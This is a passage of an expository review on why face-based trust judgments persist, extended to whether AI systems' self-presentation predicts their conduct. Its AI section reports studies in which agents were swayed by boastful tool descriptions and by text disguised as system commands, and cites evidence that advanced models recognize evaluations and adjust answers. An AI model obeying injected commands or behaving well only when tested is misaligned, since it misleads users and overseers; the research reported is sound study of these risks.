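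New evidence about a particular person can help too. In *How resistant are implicit impressions of facial trustworthiness?*, Shen and Ferguson (2021) found that it could produce a lasting change even in the automatic impression the person's face creates. Telling people to disregard appearance is less effective. Jaeger and colleagues cite both papers, along with the work on verdicts, as evidence that people keep relying on faces when told to ignore them.

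The first verdicts in the sequential experiment suggest that leaving out the photograph would be a simpler remedy, but this may put the person who does it at a disadvantage. Jaeger and Efendić showed 76 students profiles of people offering a free place to stay and removed the photographs from a quarter of the profiles. The students were less willing to stay with hosts who had no photograph, by 0.85 points on a 7-point scale. In 461 listings on a ride-sharing website, drivers with a photograph also charged more for otherwise equivalent rides.

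In the experiment, three-quarters of the hosts showed their faces, so guests may have taken a missing photograph as a sign that the host had something to hide. If the website removed every host's photograph, guests could infer nothing about a particular host from a missing one, and they would have to choose using other information, such as reviews.

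## Theory: why an unreliable appearance goes on being trusted

People keep relying on faces even after being warned about the bias, although faces are such weak evidence. If people agree about faces without being right, they must share something other than knowledge of how the people pictured behave, and a theory has to explain what that is. Looking trustworthy also brings loans and partners, so cheats want the look as much as honest people do. The theory therefore also has to explain what stops the look from becoming a reliable sign of honesty.

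### An evolved detector

One answer to the first question is that natural selection gave everyone the same ability to detect character from faces. Jaeger and colleagues explain that this ability would be useful because cooperating benefits a person only if the other person cooperates too, and a face is often all we know about a stranger. But people with this ability should judge new faces accurately, and the pooled correlation of .14 only slightly supports that.

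Over and Cook (2018), in *Where do spontaneous first impressions of faces come from?*, object that supporters of an innate ability to form these impressions haven't said exactly what people inherit. It could be part of how they see faces, part of how they understand character, or the link between the two. Over and Cook also dispute some supporters' argument that impressions are too fast and automatic to be learned, because reading is learned and is also fast and automatic. In the Stroop task, people are slow to name the colour of the ink when the word spells a different colour, because they can't help reading it.

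*The cultural learning account of first impressions* (Cook, Eggleston and Over, 2022) adds that it's unclear how selection could have favoured inaccurate inherited knowledge, since it wouldn't have benefited the people who had it.

### Overgeneralization

Oosterhof and Todorov avoid that objection by treating judgments of trustworthiness as an overgeneralization. On their view, people evolved to read real expressions rather than character, but they sometimes mistake the shape of a resting face for an expression. They agree on which faces look trustworthy because they all read expressions in much the same way, even when they make this mistake.

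Such mistakes could persist under natural selection even if they were common. Suppose that avoiding a harmless stranger does 1 unit of harm and approaching a furious one does 50. Avoiding someone is then the better choice whenever the chance that they are furious is above 1 in 51, so a good rule would produce dozens of false alarms for every real threat. But this reasoning explains misplaced distrust better than misplaced trust, because someone who mistakes the shape of a cheat's mouth for a friendly smile may lose money.

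The psychologist Leslie Zebrowitz has studied a similar response to babyish faces. Adults with round faces and large eyes strike people in many countries as naive, and Over and Cook cite work by Zebrowitz and others in which infantile features made faces look trustworthy. In Oosterhof and Todorov's computer-made faces, the trustworthy-looking versions also looked more babyish, but this link disappeared when the researchers hid the eyes, nose and mouth. They note that a larger gap between the eyes and eyebrows makes a face look both more babyish and more trustworthy. A scowl lowers the brows, so some of the features that make a face look babyish may also make it look less angry.

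If the overgeneralization theory is right, people who have trouble recognizing emotions should also judge trustworthiness in unusual ways, and Over and Cook cite two studies that found this. But the theory can't explain every impression, because some features that affect how people judge a face, such as glasses, don't resemble a facial expression or a baby's features.

### Learning from stories and pictures

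Over and Cook propose that people learn to pair faces with characters, an account they call *trait inference mapping*. It has three parts:

1. People store faces by how they differ from one another, in a mental "face space" that develops with the faces they see.
2. They store what they know about character separately, in a "trait space".
3. When one kind of face keeps appearing with one kind of character, a link forms between the two. A stranger with a similar face then brings that character to mind automatically.

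Personal experience alone would not make people agree on which faces look trustworthy. If faces reveal little about character, one child may meet a kind neighbour with narrow eyes and another a cruel one, and they will learn different associations. Over and Cook propose that people agree because both children also see the same villains. Illustrated fairy tales, animated films and the typecasting of actors pair faces with characters far more consistently than life does. Propaganda makes such pairings deliberately, as in the anti-Chinese pictures that circulated in California in the 1870s.

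Adults then pass these pairings of faces and traits on to children. Cook and colleagues describe research in which parents and children looked at pictures of strangers together, and the parents spontaneously mentioned what the people were probably like. Children also learn from other people's reactions. When other children responded badly to a face, observers came to see that face and new faces resembling it as untrustworthy.

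Over and Cook accept that people may be born with a warm response to babyish faces and an aversion to disfigured ones, which would make some pairings of face and trait easier to learn. But they don't count such a response as a judgment of character, since people recoil from snakes without thinking them dishonest.

### Evidence that separates the explanations

| | Evolved detector | Overgeneralization | Trait inference mapping |
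|---|---|---|---|
| Are impressions accurate? | Yes, at least slightly | Not necessarily | Only if the pairings people learned are true |
| Which features matter? | Those that go with honest behavior | Those that resemble an expression or a baby | Any feature, including recent inventions |
| When do impressions appear? | Possibly in infancy | Once children can read expressions | Gradually, with exposure |
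| Do cultures agree? | Yes | Yes, if they read expressions alike | Less where their stories and pictures differ |

Glasses provide the clearest evidence that people can learn first impressions. People look more intelligent to others when they wear glasses, and Over and Cook cite studies in which they also looked more trustworthy. Glasses have existed for less than 800 years, too short a time for people to have evolved a response to them. Yet Cook and colleagues report that children link glasses with intelligence at about the age when they begin to agree on who looks trustworthy, between three and five. Adults make the link after seeing a face for 100 milliseconds and find it hard to ignore. So a learned impression can appear early in life and form quickly and automatically, though this doesn't show that all first impressions are learned.

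Studies of infants offer ambiguous evidence that these impressions are partly innate. Seven-month-old babies look longer at faces that adults find trustworthy, before they have had much chance to learn from stories. But the trustworthy faces in these studies also looked slightly happy and the untrustworthy ones slightly angry, so the babies may just have preferred the happier faces. Over and Cook point out that sheep also prefer smiling human faces to angry ones, which suggests that this preference doesn't depend on judging character.

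Evidence from other cultures is mixed. Among the Dan people of West Africa, masks with narrow eyes and an oval face represent mild-mannered characters, and masks with large, protruding eyes represent aggressive ones. Western artists, however, often use large eyes to suggest trustworthiness. Cook and colleagues also cite a study by Zebrowitz and colleagues in which American students agreed very closely about white faces, while the Tsimane' of Bolivia barely agreed with one another about the same faces. But country and region explained very little of the variation in the ratings that Hester and colleagues analysed. If shared films explain this similarity across countries, Over and Cook need to test their theory in places with different films.

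In one proposed test, a round face and a white beard should make an old man look more generous in countries where Santa Claus is a familiar figure than they do elsewhere.

Twin studies cannot rule out an inherited trustworthiness detector that everyone shares. Over and Cook predicted that identical twins would be no more alike in their impressions than fraternal twins, and a later study by Sutherland and colleagues did find only a small role for genes. But twin studies explain only differences between people, and such a detector would not create any.

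Overgeneralization and learning may each explain part of the agreement. Cook and colleagues now argue that researchers should separate impressions based on expressions from those based on fixed features, such as face shape. Reading expressions could explain why babies and people in distant cultures respond alike to a hint of a smile, and learning could explain the rest. To separate the two, they suggest showing raters each person with the same set of expressions, from happy to angry, so that raters can learn the face's fixed shape and can't rely on one apparent smile. If people from different cultures still agreed about who looked trustworthy, misread expressions would be a less likely explanation.

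### Cues, signals and costs

Both theories explain why observers agree, but not why people who look trustworthy aren't more honest than others. That depends partly on what people gain by looking trustworthy. A *cue* is any feature, such as a heavy brow, that observers use to infer something. A *signal* is a feature, such as a smile for a profile picture, that someone produces or keeps because of its effect on observers.

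Suppose trustors in the Zurich game send their 10 francs, which are then tripled to 30, only to people who look honest. An honest trustee returns half and gains 15 francs. A cheat returns nothing and gains 30, so the cheat gains twice as much from looking honest.

Anyone who can adopt a trustworthy appearance will do so if it costs less than they gain from being trusted. An honest trustee gains 15 francs and a cheat gains 30, so the appearance distinguishes them only if it costs the honest trustee less than 15 francs and the cheat more than 30.

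| Cost to honest trustee | Cost to cheat | Honest trustee's net gain | Cheat's net gain | Who adopts the appearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 25 | Both |
| 20 | 20 | −5 | 10 | Only the cheat |
| 35 | 35 | −20 | −5 | Neither |
| 5 | 35 | 10 | −5 | Only the honest trustee |

If a trustworthy appearance costs honest people and cheats 5 francs each, both adopt it, and it doesn't help anyone tell them apart. Raising the price to 20 francs for everyone doesn't help, because honest people drop out first and the appearance becomes a sign of a cheat. An expensive suit is therefore a poor sign of honesty unless something makes it harder for cheats to get one.

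The model fits some parts of a person's appearance better than others. People choose their grooming and photographs and have some control over their expressions. Honest and dishonest borrowers need about the same few minutes to take a flattering picture. But nobody chooses their bone structure, so a cheat can't adopt an honest-looking jaw to gain trust. Any selection on bone structure has to act over generations, through who has more children.

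### Frank's case for emotions that are hard to fake

The economist Robert Frank argued that emotional expressions could meet the condition in the last row of the table. In *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (1987), he gives the example of blushing. It embarrasses someone caught in a lie, but a person known to blush has an advantage whenever others need to trust them.

*Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason* (Collins, 2012) summarizes Frank's 1988 book, *Passions Within Reason*, which develops the idea that someone who would feel guilty about cheating is committed to honesty even when cheating would be more profitable. If guilt and sympathy show in ways that people can't easily control, others can recognize such a person and trust them. In the trust game, a trustee with a visible conscience earns 15 francs, while a visible cheat is never trusted and earns nothing. The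 honest trustee profits from having a conscience, even though profit isn't why they return the money.

For this to work, observers have to read emotions well. If they always trust honest people and trust cheats half the time, both types earn 15 francs on average. Honesty therefore pays better only if observers trust honest people more than twice as often as they trust cheats. The six conversation studies that Sparks and colleagues combined fall short of that ratio. If half of all players cooperate, their result corresponds to trusting about 60% of cooperators and 40% of defectors. With the payoffs used here, honest trustees would earn 9 francs on average and cheats 12. People might still do better by being honest if they expect to meet again or care about their reputation, but then their faces would be only part of the reason.

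Frank expected some cheats to persist. Suppose a trustor can spend 1 franc to study a trustee closely enough to be sure whether they are a cheat, and catching a cheat saves 10 francs. Studying trustees then pays only if more than one in ten is a cheat. If cheats are rarer than that, trustors stop checking and cheats do well, but when cheats are more common, trustors check and cheats earn nothing, so their share would hover around 10%.

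Collins doubts that emotion is as hard to fake as Frank's theory requires, since many psychopaths manage to seem trustworthy. If cheats fail mainly because people find them out and remember what they did, reputation does more than emotion to keep people honest.

*Smiling is a Costly Signal of Cooperation Opportunities* (2011) gives Frank some support. In its experiment, trustees recorded video clips that trustors watched before deciding whether to send money. Trustees found it hard to smile convincingly on demand, and those who did were trusted more. However, trustees playing for higher stakes smiled more convincingly, apparently because they tried harder. Cheats have more to gain from being trusted than honest people do, so this suggests they should try hardest. The model requires convincing smiles to be harder for cheats than for honest people, which the experiment didn't show.

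Expressions may also be a poor guide to emotions. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett and colleagues, 2019) concludes that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but that expressions vary a great deal between people and situations. A scowl often has nothing to do with anger. *Facial Displays Are Tools for Social Influence* (Crivelli and Fridlund) goes further and argues that people use facial displays to influence others, not to reveal what they feel. If so, a smile may show only that someone, honest or not, wants to be trusted.

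### The problem of imitators

Even if an honest-looking face was once a reliable sign of honesty, it might not stay one. Jaeger and colleagues summarize this objection from Efferson and Vogt (2013) and McCullough and Reed (2016). Anyone who has the trusted feature but behaves selfishly gets the benefits of trust without repaying it, so imitators should spread.

Suppose that children inherit both a trusted face and a tendency to be honest or to cheat. At first, nine in ten people with the face are honest. If people have children in proportion to what they earn from being trusted, cheats have twice as many as honest people do, and the ratio of cheats to honest people doubles every generation:

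| Generation | Cheats for every 9 honest people | Share of cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 10% |
| 1 | 2 | 18% |
| 2 | 4 | 31% |
| 3 | 8 | 47% |
| 4 | 16 | 64% |

Being trusted surely has a much smaller effect on how many children real people have. If cheats had only 1% more children than honest people, the ratio of cheats to honest people would take about 70 generations, or roughly 1,750 years, to double. But it would still rise unless something else offset their advantage.

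Efferson and Vogt tested whether facial width, the feature studied in *Valid Facial Cues to Cooperation and Trust*, is a reliable cue. If people trusted narrow-faced men more, narrow-faced cheats would do especially well. Facial width could therefore stay reliable only if the same biological cause shaped both face and behavior, so that narrow-faced cheats were rare. The evidence that testosterone is that cause is now weak.

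Biologists call an imaginary feature of this kind a *green beard*. People with the beard cooperate with anyone else who has one, and cooperation breaks down once someone is born with the beard but no wish to cooperate. *The red-beard evolutionary explanation of human sociality* defends Frank by arguing that emotions are different, because the same emotion causes both the cooperative behavior and its visible mark. For example, a person who no longer felt the guilt that made them cooperate would also stop blushing.

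This is a good answer to the problem of imitators if such emotions exist, but according to the paper, nobody yet knows which emotions have a distinct mark of their own. Frank's argument also offers little support for judging people from neutral photographs, because the shape of a nose doesn't change with guilt, and asking people to look neutral removes the evidence that Frank thought was hard to fake. Weak accuracy with such pictures is therefore much stronger evidence against the idea that bone structure reliably shows trustworthiness than against Frank's argument.

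*Emotions as strategic signals* challenges the game theory behind Frank's account, arguing that it relies on a version of *constrained maximization*. This is the philosopher David Gauthier's idea that a rational person would adopt a policy of cooperating with others who have the same policy. Critics object that once a partner has sent the money, a person who cares only about their own gain has no reason to stick to the policy. Frank can answer that guilt gives them a reason, but he then has to show that guilt both keeps people to the policy and is visible to others.

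### Why experience doesn't correct the impression

People can go on relying on a trustworthy appearance, even though it carries so little information, because they mostly learn about the people they choose to trust. Suppose that 70% of trustees return 15 francs and the rest return nothing, whatever they look like. A trustor who sends 10 francs to each of 100 people who look trustworthy gets back 1,050 francs for her 1,000, so her method seems to work. If she turned away 100 others because they looked untrustworthy, she never finds out that they would have earned her the same profit.

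When people do see how someone behaves, their first impression can affect how they interpret it. Cook and colleagues describe a study in which adults read about ambiguous incidents involving children and were more likely to treat a bad outcome as an accident if the child looked trustworthy. Over and Cook also expect children to remember best the occasions when people acted as their faces suggested. If Slepian and Ames are right that people come to behave as others expect, some people will really behave as their faces suggest, partly because others expected them to, and this will seem to confirm the impression.

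Early learning may also be hard to replace. In conditioning experiments, people and animals who learn that a stimulus no longer predicts a reward often expect the reward again in a different setting. The new lesson exists alongside the old one and applies mainly where they learned it. Over and Cook suggest that associations between faces and character learned in childhood may last in the same way. A manager who learns on a training course to distrust her impressions of faces might rely on them again when she interviews someone in her office.

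## Studies of AI systems: whether a polished self-presentation predicts conduct

People also have to decide whether to trust AI systems. The systems they ask for advice usually appear only as text. Most are large language models, which developers train on enormous amounts of writing to continue a text, and then train further to answer questions and carry out tasks. If such a system has anything like a trustworthy face, it must be part of its *self-presentation*, meaning what it shows or states about itself.

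A feature of an AI system would play the part of a trustworthy face if it met three conditions:

1. Observers read it quickly and in much the same way.
2. It changes how much they trust the system.
3. It is only weakly tied to what the system does.

A record of past errors might meet the first two conditions, but it fails the third if it predicts future errors well. The colour of a chat window probably meets the third, but it does no harm if it doesn't affect how much people trust the system.

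The table lists four candidates. The observers may be people or other AI systems, since some systems now choose tools and suppliers for people.

| Candidate | Do observers read it alike? | Does it change trust? | Is it weakly tied to conduct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long, confident explanations | Moderately | Yes | Yes, if conduct means giving correct answers |
| Answers to personality questionnaires | Conjecture | Conjecture | Mostly |
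| Stated values | Conjecture | Conjecture | Partly |
| Descriptions of tools and businesses | Partly | Yes, for many models | Conjecture |

Where the table says "conjecture", the condition is plausible, but the studies behind that row measured something else.

### Long and confident explanations

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people can tell from a model's explanation whether its answer is right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions on subjects such as physics, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions. In the first experiment, 122 people read the answers and explanations and estimated how likely each answer was to be correct.

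Participants could barely tell the models' correct answers from their incorrect ones. Given one of each, a typical participant had more confidence in the correct answer 59% or 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The models had also assigned each answer a probability, which participants didn't see. The correct answer had the higher probability about 75% to 78% of the time, so the probabilities contained information about the models' reliability that their explanations didn't convey.

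Participants still did slightly better than one person judging faces, who would pick the better-behaved of two people about 52% of the time, according to the pooled evidence. But this experiment was about whether answers were correct, which depends more on what a model has learned than on anything like honesty.

In the second experiment, the models explained their answers in nine ways, combining three levels of confidence ("sure", "somewhat sure" and "not sure") with three lengths. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while the shortest versions had about 9 words and gave no reasons. People had more confidence in an answer when the explanation sounded surer or was longer. But long explanations did not help them tell correct answers from incorrect ones. They gave the correct answer more confidence than the incorrect one 54% of the time with long explanations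 and 57% of the time with no reasons.

Participants agreed moderately about which styles deserved confidence. The average correlation between two participants' ratings was about .55 for GPT-3.5 and PaLM2, and .34 for GPT-4o. These figures aren't directly comparable to the lower correlation of about .25 between two people rating faces, because they use each person's average confidence in each of the nine styles, and averages are steadier than single ratings. A third of the styles also included an explicit statement that the model wasn't sure, which any attentive reader would notice. The experiment didn't measure how quickly people formed their impressions, so it tests only half of the first condition.

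People acted on the explanations too. On the multiple-choice questions, they gave the model's answer as their own 82% of the time, although the models were right only about half the time. Relying on the model was probably sensible, because most participants knew little about the subjects. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, but would have been right 39% of the time if they had kept its answer.

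All three models are now old, and newer ones may express doubt differently.

### Answers to personality questionnaires

Researchers also give language models the self-report personality questionnaires they give to people. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared six models before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The trained versions scored higher on openness and agreeableness and lower on neuroticism, and their answers on most traits varied less from one run to the next.

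Han and colleagues then tested whether these answers predicted behavior in 12 trained models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o and several versions of Llama and Qwen. In one task, the models played a card game that measures risk-taking. In another, they answered moral dilemmas and were then told that the user disagreed, to test whether they would change their answers to agree. Other tasks measured social bias and how well the models' confidence matched their accuracy.

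Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Chance alone should produce about 5%, so some of the questionnaire answers may have carried information. But only 52% of the significant links ran in the direction that psychologists find in people, close to the 50% expected by chance, so assuming that a trait means the same thing in a model as in a person would not have helped anyone use that information. Instructing a model to be agreeable made its questionnaire answers far more agreeable but had little consistent effect on how often it gave in to users.

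The test may have been too hard, because broad traits also predict particular acts poorly in people, with correlations that rarely exceed .20. Knowing whether someone calls herself cautious does little to help predict how many cards she will turn over in a game. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by largely the same team, instead asked 11 models about the specific behavior, such as whether they intended to turn over cards carefully in this game.

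When the questions and the task came in the same conversation, the answers predicted behavior about as well as people's stated intentions do. The correlation averaged .40 across the tasks on risk, honesty and giving in to users. Broad personality traits barely predicted behavior under the same conditions, with correlations of .06 to .07 at best.

However, a model's earlier answers are part of the text it works from, so it may just be staying consistent with them. Kocielnik and colleagues tested this by putting the questions and the task in separate conversations. The link between answers and conduct collapsed for giving in to users but remained for honesty. It also remained for social bias, but was negative, as stronger intentions to avoid bias went with more stereotyped responses. This second test is closer to ordinary use, because someone who questions a system and later gives it work will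 usually start a new conversation.

The correlation also varied greatly between models. Within a single conversation, it averaged .75 for Claude 4.5 Haiku and −.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A user who had learned to trust the first model's descriptions of itself would have misread the second, even though the same company made both.

These correlations compare runs of one model under different settings. A customer choosing between models needs to know whether those that describe themselves as cautious are more cautious than the others. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tested this with 300 questions about habits found in language models, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers. Each model answered every question 30 times. The models also responded to 20 everyday requests, and 151 people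 rated a sample of the responses.

The models' descriptions of themselves correlated with people's ratings at only .09 on average (95% interval −.07 to .18). That interval includes .14, the pooled correlation for faces, so the models' self-descriptions may be about as informative as faces are.

Noise in the ratings doesn't explain the result. People's ratings correlated at .51 with those of three AI judges, and were most reliable for guardedness, meaning how readily a model refuses or holds back. Yet the models' descriptions of their own guardedness correlated at −.14 with people's ratings of it. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded. The correlation was highest for verbosity, at .40, but with only 25 models even that could be due to chance.

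The questionnaire had high internal consistency, with a Cronbach's alpha of at least .93 for every trait, but a model can give consistent answers that are untrue.

*AgentHabit* (2026) reports somewhat better results for behavior during everyday tasks. Fourteen models answered multiple-choice questions about what they typically do, such as how they respond when they can't satisfy all of a user's requirements. They picked their most common behavior 50.9% of the time, compared with 33.3% for random guessing.

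Random guessing is a weak benchmark here, as it is for faces. Suppose 10 of the 14 models usually respond to impossible requirements the same way. Someone who ignored the models' answers and guessed that response for every model would be right for 71% of them.

### Stated values

*Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compared the values that ten AI models endorsed in a questionnaire with the values their choices expressed in written scenarios. The two correlated at .32 on average. People who took the same tests also showed a gap between their stated values and their choices, with a correlation of .41.

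A correlation of .32 is more than twice the pooled figure for faces. But choosing an option in a story is a weak test of conduct. A model that chooses honesty for a fictional accountant might behave differently when it has a target to meet and access to real accounts.

*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) used a test closer to ordinary use, comparing the values that models stated with the dialogue they then wrote in 4,941 scenarios. The dialogue often did not match the stated values, even when the models reasoned explicitly first, so the reasoning a system displays is at best a partial guide to what it will do. Checking and rewriting the finished dialogue brought it into line with the stated values more reliably than intervening in the reasoning did.

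These experiments compared AI systems' statements with their behavior, but they do not show whether people trust a system more when it professes good values. People probably do, since the viewers in Lyon put more trust in people who had made a promise. That evidence is only suggestive, because a promise from a person with something to lose may be more persuasive than a statement from a program.

### When the observer is an AI system

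An AI system that carries out tasks must often choose between tools, such as two programs that look up the weather. It receives each tool's name, required inputs and description, which the tool's developer usually writes. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave models pairs of tools that worked identically and changed only the description of one, much as the Zurich researchers had changed only the trustees' faces.

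One edit added a sentence that called the tool the most effective for the purpose and recommended using it whenever possible. GPT-4.1 then used the edited tool correctly in 78.3% of tests and the original in 10.5%. For Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, the figures were 66.9% and 8.5%. When the researchers combined several edits, both models used the edited tool more than 11 times as often as the original. Faghih and colleagues ran every test with the tools in both orders, because the models were much more likely to choose whichever tool came first.

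In a wider comparison, the assertive sentence was highly effective with all ten models. The most sensitive was o4-mini, which OpenAI had trained to reason before answering, so this training did not protect it. The effects of other kinds of advertising varied by model. A claim that the tool was actively maintained worked better on OpenAI's models than on the rest, and mentioning a famous company or person influenced GPT-4.1 but hardly affected Qwen2.5-7B.

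The experiment shows that descriptions influence which tool a model chooses. The two tools were identical, so a model lost nothing by picking the one with the bolder description. To measure harm, researchers would have to give the bolder description to the worse tool.

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), mostly at Microsoft, built a simulated market where AI agents bought meals or contractors' services from other AI agents. Some businesses put false claims in their descriptions, such as invented awards, made-up customer reviews or warnings that competitors' food was unsafe. Others included text disguised as a system command telling agents to buy from them.

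These manipulations had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had little effect on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, though a fake emergency command sometimes worked on Gemini. GPT-4o and two smaller models, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4b, were much easier to manipulate. The invented awards and reviews worked especially well on the two smaller models.

In both studies, GPT-4.1 was tested, and it was easily swayed by a boast about a tool but hardly at all by one about a restaurant, possibly because agents in the market could ask businesses about their menus and prices, whereas the two tools differed only in their descriptions. Rezlescu and colleagues found that people similarly rely much less on a partner's face once they have seen the partner's record. But the two AI studies also differed in their instructions and the kinds of claims they tested, so this explanation needs a direct test.

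Agents that resisted false claims were still poor shoppers. Every model chose the first offer it received 60% to 100% of the time when three businesses competed, so businesses could gain more by replying quickly than by offering a better meal.

AI systems may also share a bias toward the way other AI systems present themselves. In Contreras's study, models' self-described responsiveness (roughly, how adaptable and engaging they are) correlated at .53 with AI judges' ratings but only .18 with people's. A developer who used only AI judges might wrongly conclude that the self-descriptions were accurate. The difference between the two correlations barely reached statistical significance in a single test, so it could easily be chance.

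Yeo, Churina and Jaidka (2026), in *Do You Trust Me?*, examined whether the internal activity of three small models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, reflects how trustworthy a text seems. They used 1,400 accounts people had written of their purchases, which readers had rated for trustworthiness. The researchers recorded the activity of each model's *attention heads*, the components that combine information from different parts of a text, as the model processed each account. They then trained a simple classifier on each head's activity to predict whether readers had rated the account high or low.

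The best classifiers were right 66.5% of the time for Llama, 61.8% for Qwen and 66.9% for Mistral. Picking the best classifiers partly explains these scores, because a model of this size has roughly a thousand heads and the classifiers were tested on only about 280 accounts. If high and low ratings were equally common and the heads were independent, the best of a thousand classifiers guessing at random would score about 60%. Still, Yeo and colleagues found similar patterns when they recorded activity elsewhere in the models, so chance probably doesn't explain everything.

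The classifiers predicted only perceived trustworthiness. Nobody checked whether the people who wrote the accounts were telling the truth, so the models may have picked up the same impressions that mislead human readers. If a model represents what makes a text seem trustworthy, training could make its own writing seem trustworthy too, but Yeo and colleagues didn't test that.

### Where the comparison with faces fails

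An AI system can take the same test thousands of times, which gives its users evidence they rarely have about a person. Someone who behaves honestly only half the time has a one in 16 chance of passing four honesty tests in a row. If the tests are independent, a system that fails one test in 100 has only about one chance in 23,000 of passing 1,000 in a row. Its operators can also log everything it does. Unlike conviction records, a complete log includes failures that nobody noticed at the time, which can be found later if someone reads it.

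A model's record is even more useful because every copy of one version works in the same way, so one hospital's experience with it is evidence for another hospital. How one trustee in Zurich handled 30 francs, by contrast, was no guide to what the next would do. But copies also share their faults. If 1,000 clerks each have a 1% chance of accepting a bribe, about ten will accept, whereas 1,000 copies of a model given the same offer in the same words might all refuse or nearly all accept.

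A long test record can still mislead if the tests differ from the system's actual work. Kocielnik and colleagues found that how readily a model gave in to users in one conversation didn't carry over to another, so we would learn little about the others by repeating one conversation 1,000 times. Some systems may also behave differently because they are being tested. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) cites evidence that the most advanced models can recognize an evaluation and adjust their answers. If a system behaves well only when it recognizes a test, passing another 1,000 tests would not show how it behaves the rest of the time.

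Faghih and colleagues propose giving AI agents records of tools' past performance, collected from other agents and combined by a trusted third party or through a shared protocol. The made-up reviews in the simulated market show why it matters who keeps these records, since a history that a business writes for itself is no more reliable than its other descriptions of itself.

However, developers can shape how an AI system presents itself far more directly than anything shapes a face. They can change a model's tone in one round of training, often by having people compare two replies and training the model to write more like the preferred one. If people choose the more confident of two equally accurate replies 60% of the time, training on those choices rewards confidence that adds nothing to accuracy. A confident sentence is also no harder to produce for a system that is wrong than for one that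 is right, so it does not meet the condition for a reliable signal.

Steyvers and colleagues suggest that this kind of training leads models to write overly convincing explanations, since people tend to prefer longer and more detailed ones. They didn't test this, and they also suggest another cause, that models produce text to support an answer they have already given. Contreras similarly suggests that training teaches models to describe themselves in helpful-sounding ways without making their behavior match. The changes that Han and colleagues measured before and after training fit this explanation, but they compared only the models' self-descriptions, not their behavior.

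Developers can also use this control to make a presentation more informative, which nobody can do with the shape of a face. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the cases in which an explanation's wording matched the probability the model had assigned to its answer, with "I am not sure" for low probabilities and "I am sure" for high ones. Between a correct and an incorrect answer, people then had more confidence in the correct one 65% to 69% of the time, up from about 59%. The researchers had chosen the cut-offs between the three levels of wording to give good results on the same data, so the gain might be smaller with new questions. For GPT-3.5, the average across all the cut-offs they tried was still 65%.
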